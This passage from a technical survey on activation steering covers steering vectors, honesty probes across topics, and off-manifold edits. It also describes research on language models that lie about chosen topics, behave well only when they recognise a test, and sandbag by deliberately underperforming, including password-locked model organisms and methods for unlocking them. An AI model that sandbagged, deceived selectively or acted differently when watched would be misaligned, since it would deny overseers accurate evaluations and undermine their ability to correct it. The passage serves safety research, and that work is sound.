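| Instruction and question | All | 16 | 40 | 44 | 33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 6 | 21 | 47 | 25 |
| Instruction, question and answer | All | 23 | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Answer alone | Last | 8 | 24 | 33 | 22 |
| Answer alone | All | 12 | 19 | 28 | 20 |

The best source succeeded more than twice as often as the worst. Surprisingly, the worst source consists entirely of text showing the target behavior, even though averaging over such text is a common method. Ye and colleagues think that useful activations come from just before the model produces a behavior, and that activations recorded after the behavior has appeared are mostly a result of it.

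They tested this with 16 simple word tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once "small" is in the text, the model has finished that computation. Vectors from the token just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. In the main experiment, they also took the answer-based vectors and removed the component along a direction computed from the moment before the behavior. Success fell by 3 to 22 percentage points.

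These rates are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who had to fix the settings in advance would probably do worse. When the team chose settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the instruction-and-question source still did better than the averaged answers. More importantly, the team did not fit a constraint in this experiment. A constraint would probably depend on its data source in a similar way, in which case one fitted to finished honest answers might describe the wrong states. Deceptive models pose a further problem, because if the model ignores an instruction to be honest, the state just before its answer is the state before a lie.

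The topics in the data matter as well. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for ten concepts from two equally sized sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, and about 90 percent of the other came from a single topic cluster. The skew cut the steering score by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so it mostly represented the topic. Keeping only directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts raised the score to 0.543.

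Honest examples from a deceptive model are likely to be mostly about harmless subjects, because those are the subjects it will mostly be honest about. A vector or manifold fitted to these examples could fail to separate honesty from harmless subject matter. The remedy is to collect honest and dishonest answers on the same topics, where the model gives both.

A researcher can also check candidate data before steering with it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio:

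SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The ratio's numerator is the squared distance between the average activations with and without the behavior, and its denominator is the sum of the variance within each group over all dimensions. In the honesty example, the ratio is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8, and every further dimension in which both groups vary by 1 for unrelated reasons adds 2 to the denominator. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio mostly meant that the averages had recovered that direction. The link in real models is only a correlation, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure fluency.

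### Combining honesty from one topic with another topic

Suppose a model is sometimes honest about geography but always lies about the company that made it. The recombination argument is that the missing state can be worked out from the three that occur:

honest, company ≈ (deceptive, company) + (honest, geography) − (deceptive, geography)

We can describe each state with two coordinates, one for honesty and one for topic. If deceptive talk about geography is at (−2, 0), honest talk about geography is at (2, 0), and deceptive talk about the company is at (−2, 5), then honest talk about the company should be at (2, 5). No activation in the data is near that point, but an honesty value of 2 occurs in honest talk about geography, and a topic value of 5 occurs whenever the company comes up.

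Whether a constraint allows a combination missing from the data depends on how the researcher built the constraint. Suppose 40 percent of the data is honest talk about geography, 40 percent is deceptive talk about geography, and 20 percent is deceptive talk about the company. A model that learns the joint pattern gives honest talk about the company a probability of zero, while one that treats honesty and topic as independent multiplies the share of honest talk (0.4) by the share of company talk (0.2) and gives it 8 percent. A flexible generative model tends to learn the joint pattern, including the gap, so the researcher has to build in independence deliberately.

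Recombination requires that going from deceptive to honest moves activations in the same way on both topics. This is a claim about the model's representations, and it could be true of a model that lies selectively. Recombination does not require honesty and topic to be independent in the data, and they are not, since this model never tells the truth about the company.

Shai and colleagues give some reason to expect it. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, whose outputs were merged into one token with nothing to mark the separate parts. Representing every joint state of the processes takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10, with each process in its own set of directions at right angles to the others. The team also proved that tracking the processes separately loses no information if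 they evolve independently once the tokens are known.

When the researchers broke that independence, tracking the processes separately made predictions worse. The networks still learned to track them separately first, then slowly added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. This suggests that recombination will fail where one factor depends on another. For example, training a model to lie about one subject makes honesty depend on the subject, which would reward a special representation for the pair. The experiments used artificial data, so they don't establish whether honesty and topic behave like these processes in a large language model.

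Wurgaft and colleagues controlled two grid coordinates separately, but the prompt already included every square, so their experiment doesn't test whether steering can produce new combinations. Testing that would require leaving some combinations out of the data and then steering to them.

### Whether honesty carries over between topics

Most tests of transfer use probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

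Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. But they scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another.

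Ordinary changes of subject therefore did little harm to the transfer, but it failed when the reason for lying changed. Post-training seems to weaken this transfer further. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Recombination fails in this case because the displacement from false to true learned on plain facts differs from the one that separates sycophantic lies from honest answers.

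A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, including sycophancy. This supports the view that the limit lies in the data, since broader data recovered a direction that narrow data had missed. But the broader data improved only detection, not steering. On 1,024 factual questions put to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering along directions specific to one type of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. Every effect was small, and the questions were all factual, which favored the specific directions.

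*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer also depends on the instructions in the prompt. One probe trained on arithmetic statements transferred only weakly to factual ones, but reached 0.96 when the prompts asked the model to judge whether statements were true. On harder tasks, such instructions did not fix the weak transfer. Researchers may therefore be able to choose prompts that make honesty look more alike across topics, within limits. Sandbagging shows a pattern similar to that for lies. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a direction that detected sandbagging worked across datasets but not across the mechanisms that produced it.

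Steering vectors have passed some transfer tests. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), a truthfulness vector computed from one set of questions also improved an older Llama model's answers on two other sets. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues studied a trait closer to honesty. They added a hint toward a wrong answer to each question, such as a remark from a Stanford professor, and steered models to acknowledge the hint in their reasoning.

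In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built with one kind of hint worked about as well on the other kinds, and vectors built on one of three question sets also worked on the other two. The effect depended far more on which question set was tested than on which was used to build the vector. Admissions rose by 26 percentage points on one set, but only 10 and 6 on the others. In the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, steering had almost no effect to transfer.

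*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies the nearest thing to a model that lies about chosen topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The team trained probes on 306 pairs of examples about unrelated facts, such as the blue whale being the largest mammal. These probes could also detect the censored falsehoods, so the models seem to represent truth on censored topics in much the same way as on ordinary ones.

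Changing what the models said was harder. Training one of them to be honest on unrelated topics raised the share of known facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26 to 73 percent. Unlike steering, however, this changes the weights. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship. A steering vector computed from the same 306 pairs was not among the most effective methods. Together with Ying and colleagues' results, this suggests that finding a shared representation of truth is easier than using it to change what a model says.

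### What the view predicts for each sense of "never"

If a model can be honest but isn't by default, this view predicts that a constraint fitted to ordinary conversations will block or weaken an honesty edit. Refitting the constraint with enough honest contexts on the same topics should then restore most of the edit's effect without hurting fluency. If it didn't, the constraint itself would be the likely cause, and the view would be wrong.

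If a model is not honest about some topic under any prompt tried, whether steering can make it honest there should depend on whether it represents honesty on that topic as it does on others. A researcher can check this with an honesty probe trained on other topics. If the probe fails to detect the model's lies on this topic, as factual probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, an edit that combines honesty with the topic should fail too. Even if the probe detects the lies, the edit might not work. The constraint must also treat honesty and topic as separate factors, or it will exclude the combination because it is new.

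If the true answer is beyond the model's ability, no choice of fitting data should help. If a model takes Sydney to be Australia's capital, a researcher could record its activations while a prompt states that the capital is Canberra, add them to the fitting data and steer toward them. The model might then say "Canberra", but the fact would have come from the researcher's prompt.

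## Whether an off-manifold effect belongs to the model

The source of a disposition is harder to trace than the source of a fact. If a researcher's prompt supplies the answer "Canberra" and the model repeats it, the answer clearly came from the prompt. But suppose an edit moves a deceptive model's activations far outside the high-density region, and the model starts telling the truth. The edit may have brought out honesty the model already had, or it may have produced true answers through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

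An off-manifold effect may not belong to the model, even though the later layers still run on the model's own weights. Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 reproduce a newspaper sentence it could not have seen, using its own weights, and the sentence plainly came from the input vectors. The case for attributing the effect to the model is stronger with a fixed steering vector, because the researcher computes it without looking at the test questions. If one vector makes a model answer a thousand unrelated questions truthfully, the knowledge must be the model's. It is still unclear whether the inclination to share that knowledge also belongs to the model.

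Whether an off-manifold effect belongs to the model matters more for understanding the model than for controlling it. A developer who wants control needs the steered copy to behave well and can mostly ignore how that happens. A researcher who wants to understand the unedited model uses the experiment to infer that it relies on a certain mechanism, or would act a certain way in other circumstances. That inference can be wrong if the effect starts from an unnatural state.

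### Natural parts, unnatural whole

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise the objection for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In a standard interpretability experiment, a researcher replaces part of an activation, checks whether the output changes as predicted, and concludes that this part encodes a certain variable. The conclusion assumes that the network could have been in the edited state. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which makes this assumption doubtful.

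Much gentler edits can break the assumption too. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside it. Copying the first coordinate of one into the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the center and therefore outside. In general, taking the first coordinate of u and the second of v leaves a disc of radius r whenever

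u₁² + v₂² > r²

and the worst case, with u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), ends up at r√2. Grant and colleagues prove that anyone who tries every pair of natural points must leave the natural region at some stage, unless the region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. A box is exempt because it contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. The proposal to combine honesty from one topic with another topic assumes, in effect, that those two coordinates form a box.

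The proposition shows that some swaps leave the region, but not how many do or how far they go. Grant and colleagues therefore measured the effect of three common methods on trained networks: adding a difference-in-means vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, which learns which directions to swap so that they match the variables of a proposed algorithm. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline from comparing natural activations with each other. Such methods can still predict behavior very accurately, so accuracy is not a sign that the edited states are natural.

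### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. For a computation ψ and a set X of activations, the changes it ignores are

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Suppose the later layers use only the sign of one number in the activation. Changing that number from 2 to 5 then doesn't change the output, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of the activation. The edit doesn't undermine a claim about what those layers compute overall, though it could undermine a claim about one of the steps inside them.

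A divergence is pernicious if it switches on what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural activations in that context. The paper's example is a tiny network with three units, which assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Each class has two kinds of input, and the difference-in-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
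|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B of the first kind, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B of the second kind, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering turns both kinds of B into A. With the first kind, it works only by activating unit 3, which no natural input does. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the vector had restored whatever makes an input an A.

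In the last row, the same vector gives exactly the unit values of a natural A, so one edit can work through the network's own route on one input and through a foreign route on another. Grant and colleagues also project the steered activations onto the region spanned by natural A activations. The switch to A then disappears, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the switch. But the projection moves both inputs to the midpoint between the two kinds of A, which the network doesn't classify as A, so it removes the switch that used the network's own route as well as the one that used a foreign route. If a constraint removes an effect, the effect may have been foreign, or the constraint may have used the wrong region.

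Hidden pathways can also cause problems for developers. In an extended version of the network, the output also depends on a number supplied by the context. The network classifies the steered B of the first kind as A when that number is below 0.75, but as a third class, C, when it is above 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it would not classify any unedited input as C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. Honesty that came from a hidden pathway might likewise pass every test, then be replaced by strange behavior on a topic nobody had tested. Wider testing can reduce this risk for the developer, but it helps the researcher less, because a foreign mechanism may produce the expected behavior in every test.

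The proposed remedy is to penalize divergence while learning which directions to swap. For each swap, the method averages natural activations that already have the combination of values the edited activation is supposed to have. It then adds a term to the training objective that draws the edited activation toward this average:

L_total = ε L_CL + L_DAS

L_DAS rewards the predicted behavior, L_CL (the counterfactual latent loss) measures the distance and angle from the natural average, and ε sets the balance between them. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing training on behavior alone with training on a version of L_CL alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Directions learned this way also transferred better to classes left out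 of training, and differences in divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in transfer.

That last result gives developers a reason to care about divergence too, although it comes from a small artificial network. Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and their penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence. The penalty also requires natural examples of the desired combination of values.

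*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) turns the distinction into a software check for reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. The software measures an edited activation's Mahalanobis distance from natural ones. If the distance is large, it labels the edit harmless when the score changes little and pernicious when the score changes a lot. This is a reasonable warning for someone studying a network, but it would be a poor rule for steering, where a large effect is the goal. Every successful off-manifold edit would be labeled pernicious, including those that work through the model's own mechanisms.

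### Steering at the scale of natural changes

Grant and colleagues invented their hidden pathway as an illustration. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined whether successful edits put real language models into the state they would naturally use.

The researchers started with a case in which an edit does change the information the model computes from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal record of this bit at one token, using the difference between the average activations for its two values, and left the written text unchanged.

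If the model computes from this record, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so on 80 percent of items under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent for edits of the same rank in unrelated directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit was not just pushing one answer. The model applied its usual rule even though the written bit and the internal record disagreed, which presumably never happens in an ordinary run. An effect can therefore belong to the model even when the activation as a whole is unnatural.

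Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. On the state task, a function vector produced the target state 64 percent of the time, not far below the first edit's 80 percent. But the two edits were quite different. The function vector was about twice as large, and at most 13 percent of its squared length was in the directions that hold the record.

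In the main test, a Qwen model changed verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model translated English into Spanish, both ordinary tasks. Each trial began with a prompt whose worked examples had wrong answers, such as "dog" paired with "gato". The same prompt with correct answers gave the model's natural activation at the last token. If steering recreates this natural state, pasting the natural activation into the same layer should work, and so should the steering vector when shortened to the length of the natural change.

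The table shows each edit's effect on the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over 64 new prompts. A score of 1 means the edit had the same effect as pasting in the natural activations at the tested layer and every later layer.

| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation pasted in at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shortened to natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
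| Function vector at working length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Working length relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

Both predictions failed. The vectors worked only when they were far longer than the natural change, so Shih and colleagues tested whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. They stretched four other directions to that length: the natural change for that prompt, its average over other prompts, the function vector for a different task, and a random direction. In Llama none of them scored above 0.085, so the direction mattered a great deal. In Qwen the random direction scored 0.175, but the other three scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the function vector for the correct task.

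Two of those three directions come from the natural change for the same task, so their success in Qwen is not surprising. But the third, a vector for a different task, also succeeded. This suggests that Qwen gave more right answers after a large push in any of several meaningful directions, whether or not they were related to verb tense.

The researchers ran two further tests of what the steering vector does after it is added. When they subtracted it again a few layers later, its task-specific effect vanished, so the model had not converted it into a lasting state of its own within those layers. When they changed which labels counted as correct, the unedited models' answers changed to match, but the effect of steering didn't reverse. Part of that effect was evidently to favor particular words rather than to make the model do the task.

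This is good evidence that these edits work by a route the model doesn't normally take, but weaker evidence that steering in general must do so. The tested layers were early in the network, and even the real natural activation had almost no effect there. The later layers probably get the information they need by attending to the worked examples, in which case no natural-sized edit to the last token could do much. The edit to the internal record succeeded at a modest size because the model does use that record. Shih and colleagues also chose tasks, layers and strengths that had strong effects. The figures of 77 and 26 compare the vector with the difference between two nearly identical prompts, so they don't measure how far the edit went outside the high-density region.

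### Sharp directions

A different account of why steering misfires makes no mention of natural activations. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the steering vector to which the model's output is extremely sensitive. They define a loss L(v), the average over prompts of −log p(y), where y is a word that signals the wanted behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector:

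H = ∇²L(v)

The second derivative along a direction shows how sharply the loss curves there. The directions with the greatest curvature are the *sharp* ones, where a slight change to the vector can alter the output a great deal, and differently for each input. *Flat* directions have little curvature, so their effects are smaller but steadier. The correction removes the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. If that part holds a fraction ε of the squared length, the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one is

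cos = √(1 − ε)

In the experiments, ε was typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so the similarity stayed above 0.974 and the vector lost less than 3 percent of its length.

The effect on written answers was much larger than expected from these numbers. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A difference-in-means vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests instead lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78 percent to 36–44 percent, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part raised the rate to 88–98 percent. Corrected vectors did better than uncorrected ones in all 25 settings they compared, which covered sentiment, flattery and refusal.

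They also steered with the sharp part alone. Across 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer, the next word then favored the opposite of the wanted behavior on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. Random directions gave rates of 60 to 86 percent in most settings, so a rate of 53 percent isn't evidence that sharp directions are special. The 100 percent rate for refusal in Llama, at all three layers tested, is more striking. Reversing the sharp part didn't make it a useful control either. When the team used it to try to make Qwen comply with harmful requests, Qwen fully complied only 2 percent of the time and often gave incoherent text. Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions are noise.

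By construction, sharpness is a fact about the loss. The largest term in the Hessian has the form

λ² × the average of JᵀSJ

where J is the Jacobian of the output scores and S depends only on the output probabilities. Like the pullback metric, which has the same form, it measures a step by its effect on outputs. Nothing in it says whether natural activations are common nearby. Azizi and colleagues also compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 directions along which activations vary most, and found about as much overlap as between two random sets (0.077, where 1 would mean identical sets).

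But the comparison doesn't rule out an explanation based on the manifold. In a space of several thousand dimensions, chance overlap is already close to zero, so the test could hardly show that sharp directions overlap with natural ones less than chance. An edit can also come much closer to natural activations without getting noticeably shorter. Take a vector of length 1 with 5 percent of its squared length along a direction in which natural activations have a spread of only 0.1, and the rest along directions with a spread of 1. Its Mahalanobis length is √(0.05/0.01 + 0.95) = 2.44. Removing the component along the low-spread direction lowers this to 0.97, although the cosine similarity with the original vector is still 0.975. If natural activations barely vary along sharp directions, removing those directions would have much the same effect as the projection in MANCE, and both accounts would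 be right. Measuring the natural spread along each sharp direction would show whether this is the case.

Braun points to a third possible cause of failure, how the model represents the behavior. He found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. When they point in different directions, no single vector suits every input, so steering could fail on some inputs even if every edited activation were natural and the loss gently curved. Failed steering alone therefore doesn't show that the edit left the manifold.

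### Suppressing awareness of being tested

This question matters for safety testing because language models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them all. One response is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Although this is a form of steering, its aim is to understand the unedited model, so the edited model's behavior matters only as evidence about the unedited one.

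Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports such an experiment. The company gave the model 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files. More than 80 percent of the time, the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios. The researchers then steered it away from 14 directions they had linked to awareness of testing. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real.

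All 14 edits made the model mention testing less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8 to 9 percent, but with most edits the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 percent. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios.

In the most important control, Anthropic steered along ten randomly chosen features, at the same length as the other ten. None of them produced a misaligned action, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. Random features are also a better control than random noise, because each feature represents something to the model, and in Shih and colleagues' Qwen tests the meaningful directions were the ones that imitated the right vector. They are a less exact control for the four prompt differences, which Anthropic scaled separately.

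An edit can have a natural-looking length and still be unnatural, however. Anthropic set the strengths by trial, aiming for the largest effect that didn't seriously damage the text, and left garbled answers out of the analysis. Edits chosen that way may well put activations outside the high-density region. In one scenario the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies misconduct, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its thinking. That explanation fits less well with another transcript, in which the model used data marked "DO NOT USE" to improve its results and said while doing so that this violated the policy.

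The effect also varied from test to test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, but misconduct stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model from the same training run was more easily affected.

Unsteered runs give more direct evidence about the unedited model. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from that earlier version and looked only at those that didn't mention testing. Four of the awareness features predicted which of these answers were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. This suggests that awareness restrains the model even without steering, though it explains little of the difference between answers.

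Together, these results make it likely that representations related to testing contribute to the model's good behavior in some tests. They don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8 percent of the time in real use, because subtracting a "test" direction doesn't necessarily put the model in the state it would be in if it took the situation to be real. The scenarios were also designed to tempt the model, so even a natural edit would have measured its behavior under temptation, not its average behavior. The results don't imply that the model was hiding bad intentions either, because, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind it of its principles.

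A stronger check is possible when a model's behavior outside tests is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model organism to add type hints, which are optional labels, to Python code during tests but not in deployment. Steering against awareness of testing made it write code in tests as it did when deployed. They had computed the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not have captured the trained habit. In this case the steered behavior was a good guide to the model's natural behavior. But adding type hints is a harmless habit, and an edit that slightly impairs a model's judgment might not change that habit but still affect its decision to delete a file.

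The need for such checks has grown since 2025. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of testing reportedly shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card includes almost nothing about whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much.

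## When the model supplies no examples of the wanted behavior

A model that recognizes it is being tested might sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability. Its evaluators would then have no activations from runs in which the model does its best, which are what most steering methods start from. This makes sandbagging the hardest case for a constraint that keeps steering within a model's observed activations.

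In September 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed Activation Flow, a method that uses an answer key to build substitutes for the missing activations.

### Locked models

To measure how much of a hidden ability a method recovers, researchers have to know what the model is hiding. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid the ability themselves, by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. An evaluator without the password sees only the weak answers, and the researchers can later use the password to find out how much the evaluator missed.

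Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional meets this condition, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt does not. By this definition, a locked model possesses the ability it hides, because some prompt produces the good answers. The activations behind those answers are therefore in the prompt-reachable set, even though the evaluator doesn't know the prompt.

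Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, locked three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in four ways, using four-choice science questions:

- The prompt lock is an instruction to "deliberately give a WRONG answer while appearing to try".
- The password lock is a small set of extra weights. The team trained them on 240 questions, each shown once with a password and the right letter, and once without the password and with a wrong letter.
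- The reinforcement lock comes from rewarding wrong answers whenever the prompt announces an evaluation, and right answers otherwise.
- The circuit-breaking lock starts as a password lock. Further training then makes the middle layers push activations away from their old values whenever the password is missing.

Models with the password lock get at most 3 percent of new questions right, although guessing would give 25 percent. To be wrong that reliably, a model has to work out the right answer first. This makes the locks useful as test cases, but they don't hide the model's ability well. A strategic sandbagger would do better to imitate a weaker model, as Greenblatt and colleagues' models do.

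### Opening locks with training or noise

The oldest remedy is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorize. Training on some problems also restored performance on others, including those locked with a different password.

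Other researchers found that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights could raise its scores. They hoped to use this rise to tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones. But across eleven password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, noise recovered only between 0 and 3 percent of the lost accuracy.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods under more realistic conditions. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to find those two. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, in one case by 10 percentage points on a hard science test, and the second team still misjudged three of the five. A rise in accuracy after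 training therefore shows what a model can do, but not that it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues thought that, with a lot of effort, adding noise might have worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, but that it would also have produced false alarms.

Fine-tuning is harder when nobody can write good demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combines demonstrations from a weaker model with reinforcement learning. Training on the demonstrations stops the model from deliberately answering badly, and reinforcement learning can then reward the better answers that appear. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the combination recovered 88 to 99 percent of full performance. The method depends on the model not being able to tell training from deployment. Otherwise,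 the model can perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

### The reference graft

All of these methods change the weights. Steering had a poor reputation for this purpose, because The Elicitation Game, a 2025 benchmark, had found that adding steering vectors failed to recover hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning* blames the form of the edit, and replaces addition with an operation called a reference graft:

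h' = h + (t* − h · v)v

The unit vector v points from the average locked activation to the average honest one, where "honest" means the model is trying its best. The dot product h · v is the activation's current coordinate along v, and t* is the average honest coordinate. The graft moves every activation to the same coordinate along v, instead of shifting each by the same amount as ordinary steering does.

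In one small Qwen model, the locked coordinate was −28 and the honest one was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the graft had moved the coordinate about 61 percent of the way, to about 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to 0, a common way to delete a concept, moves it only 29 percent of the way, which explains why deletion recovered on average just a third of the lost accuracy in that model. A steering vector that is too short would fail for the same reason.

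Grafting at five layers recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost accuracy in the eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 99 and 94 percent on two of the benchmark's own locked models, but only 44 percent on a third.

In Tan and colleagues' causal model of the locks, early layers write the intention to sandbag along v, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. The choice of layer matters because the next layers write the intention again if the graft comes too early, and the wrong answer is already stored in other directions if it comes too late. A graft at one well-chosen layer recovered at least 70 percent of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs with the prompt, password and reinforcement locks. In some of the failed runs, the layers wrote the intention and determined the answer at the same time, which left no layer in between for the graft. In the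 circuit-breaking lock this happens throughout the middle layers, and the single-layer graft failed in all 15 runs.

A more complete edit also opened that lock. When a model reads a password, each layer stores vectors for the password's tokens, and attention uses these vectors when the model processes later tokens. The team saved the vectors and inserted them into runs without the password in the prompt. They proved that this gives the question exactly the same activations as the password would have, and accuracy recovered fully on every model. The edit stays natural even by the strictest standard, because it recreates a state that a prompt can produce.

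Vectors saved from a wrong password, with different digits or even a different word, worked equally well. By the same proof, an ordinary prompt with that wrong password would also unlock the model.

With only two pairs of honest and locked runs, the graft recovered 97 percent of the lost accuracy in two models, and with five pairs it recovered all of it. As with detecting sandbagging, the pairs can come from another subject but not from another mechanism. A direction taken from a prompt lock recovered almost nothing on a password lock. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28 percent.

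### Building activations from an answer key

Activation Flow starts from k questions whose correct answers the evaluator knows. For each question, the locked model scores each of the four answer letters. The target keeps the wrong letters' scores and sets the correct letter's score to 5 more than the highest of them. If the scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 6, 3 and 1, and the answer is C, the target is 2, 6, 11 and 1. This makes C about 150 times as probable as B.

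The method then looks for a single vector x, called the shift, that moves all the scores to their targets when added to the activation of every question at one layer. Write F(x) for the list of all the scores after adding x, which has 160 entries for 40 questions, and J(x) for its Jacobian. Let γ(t) be a straight path from the present scores, at t = 0, to the targets, at t = 1. If the scores are to follow this path, the shift has to obey

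J(x(t)) ẋ(t) = γ̇(t), with x(0) = 0

where a dot means the rate of change with t. The left side is how fast the scores change as x moves, and the right side is how fast they should change. The algorithm solves this equation for ẋ, takes a small step, recalculates J and repeats. Tan and colleagues used 40 steps, each of which also corrects the error left by the steps before it.

Many different shifts satisfy the equation. In Qwen2.5-7B, x has 3,584 numbers, but 40 questions give only 160 equations. x can therefore move in 3,424 independent directions without changing any of the 160 scores, at least for small movements. Similarly, a robot arm with more joints than it needs can hold a cup in one place with its elbow in many positions.

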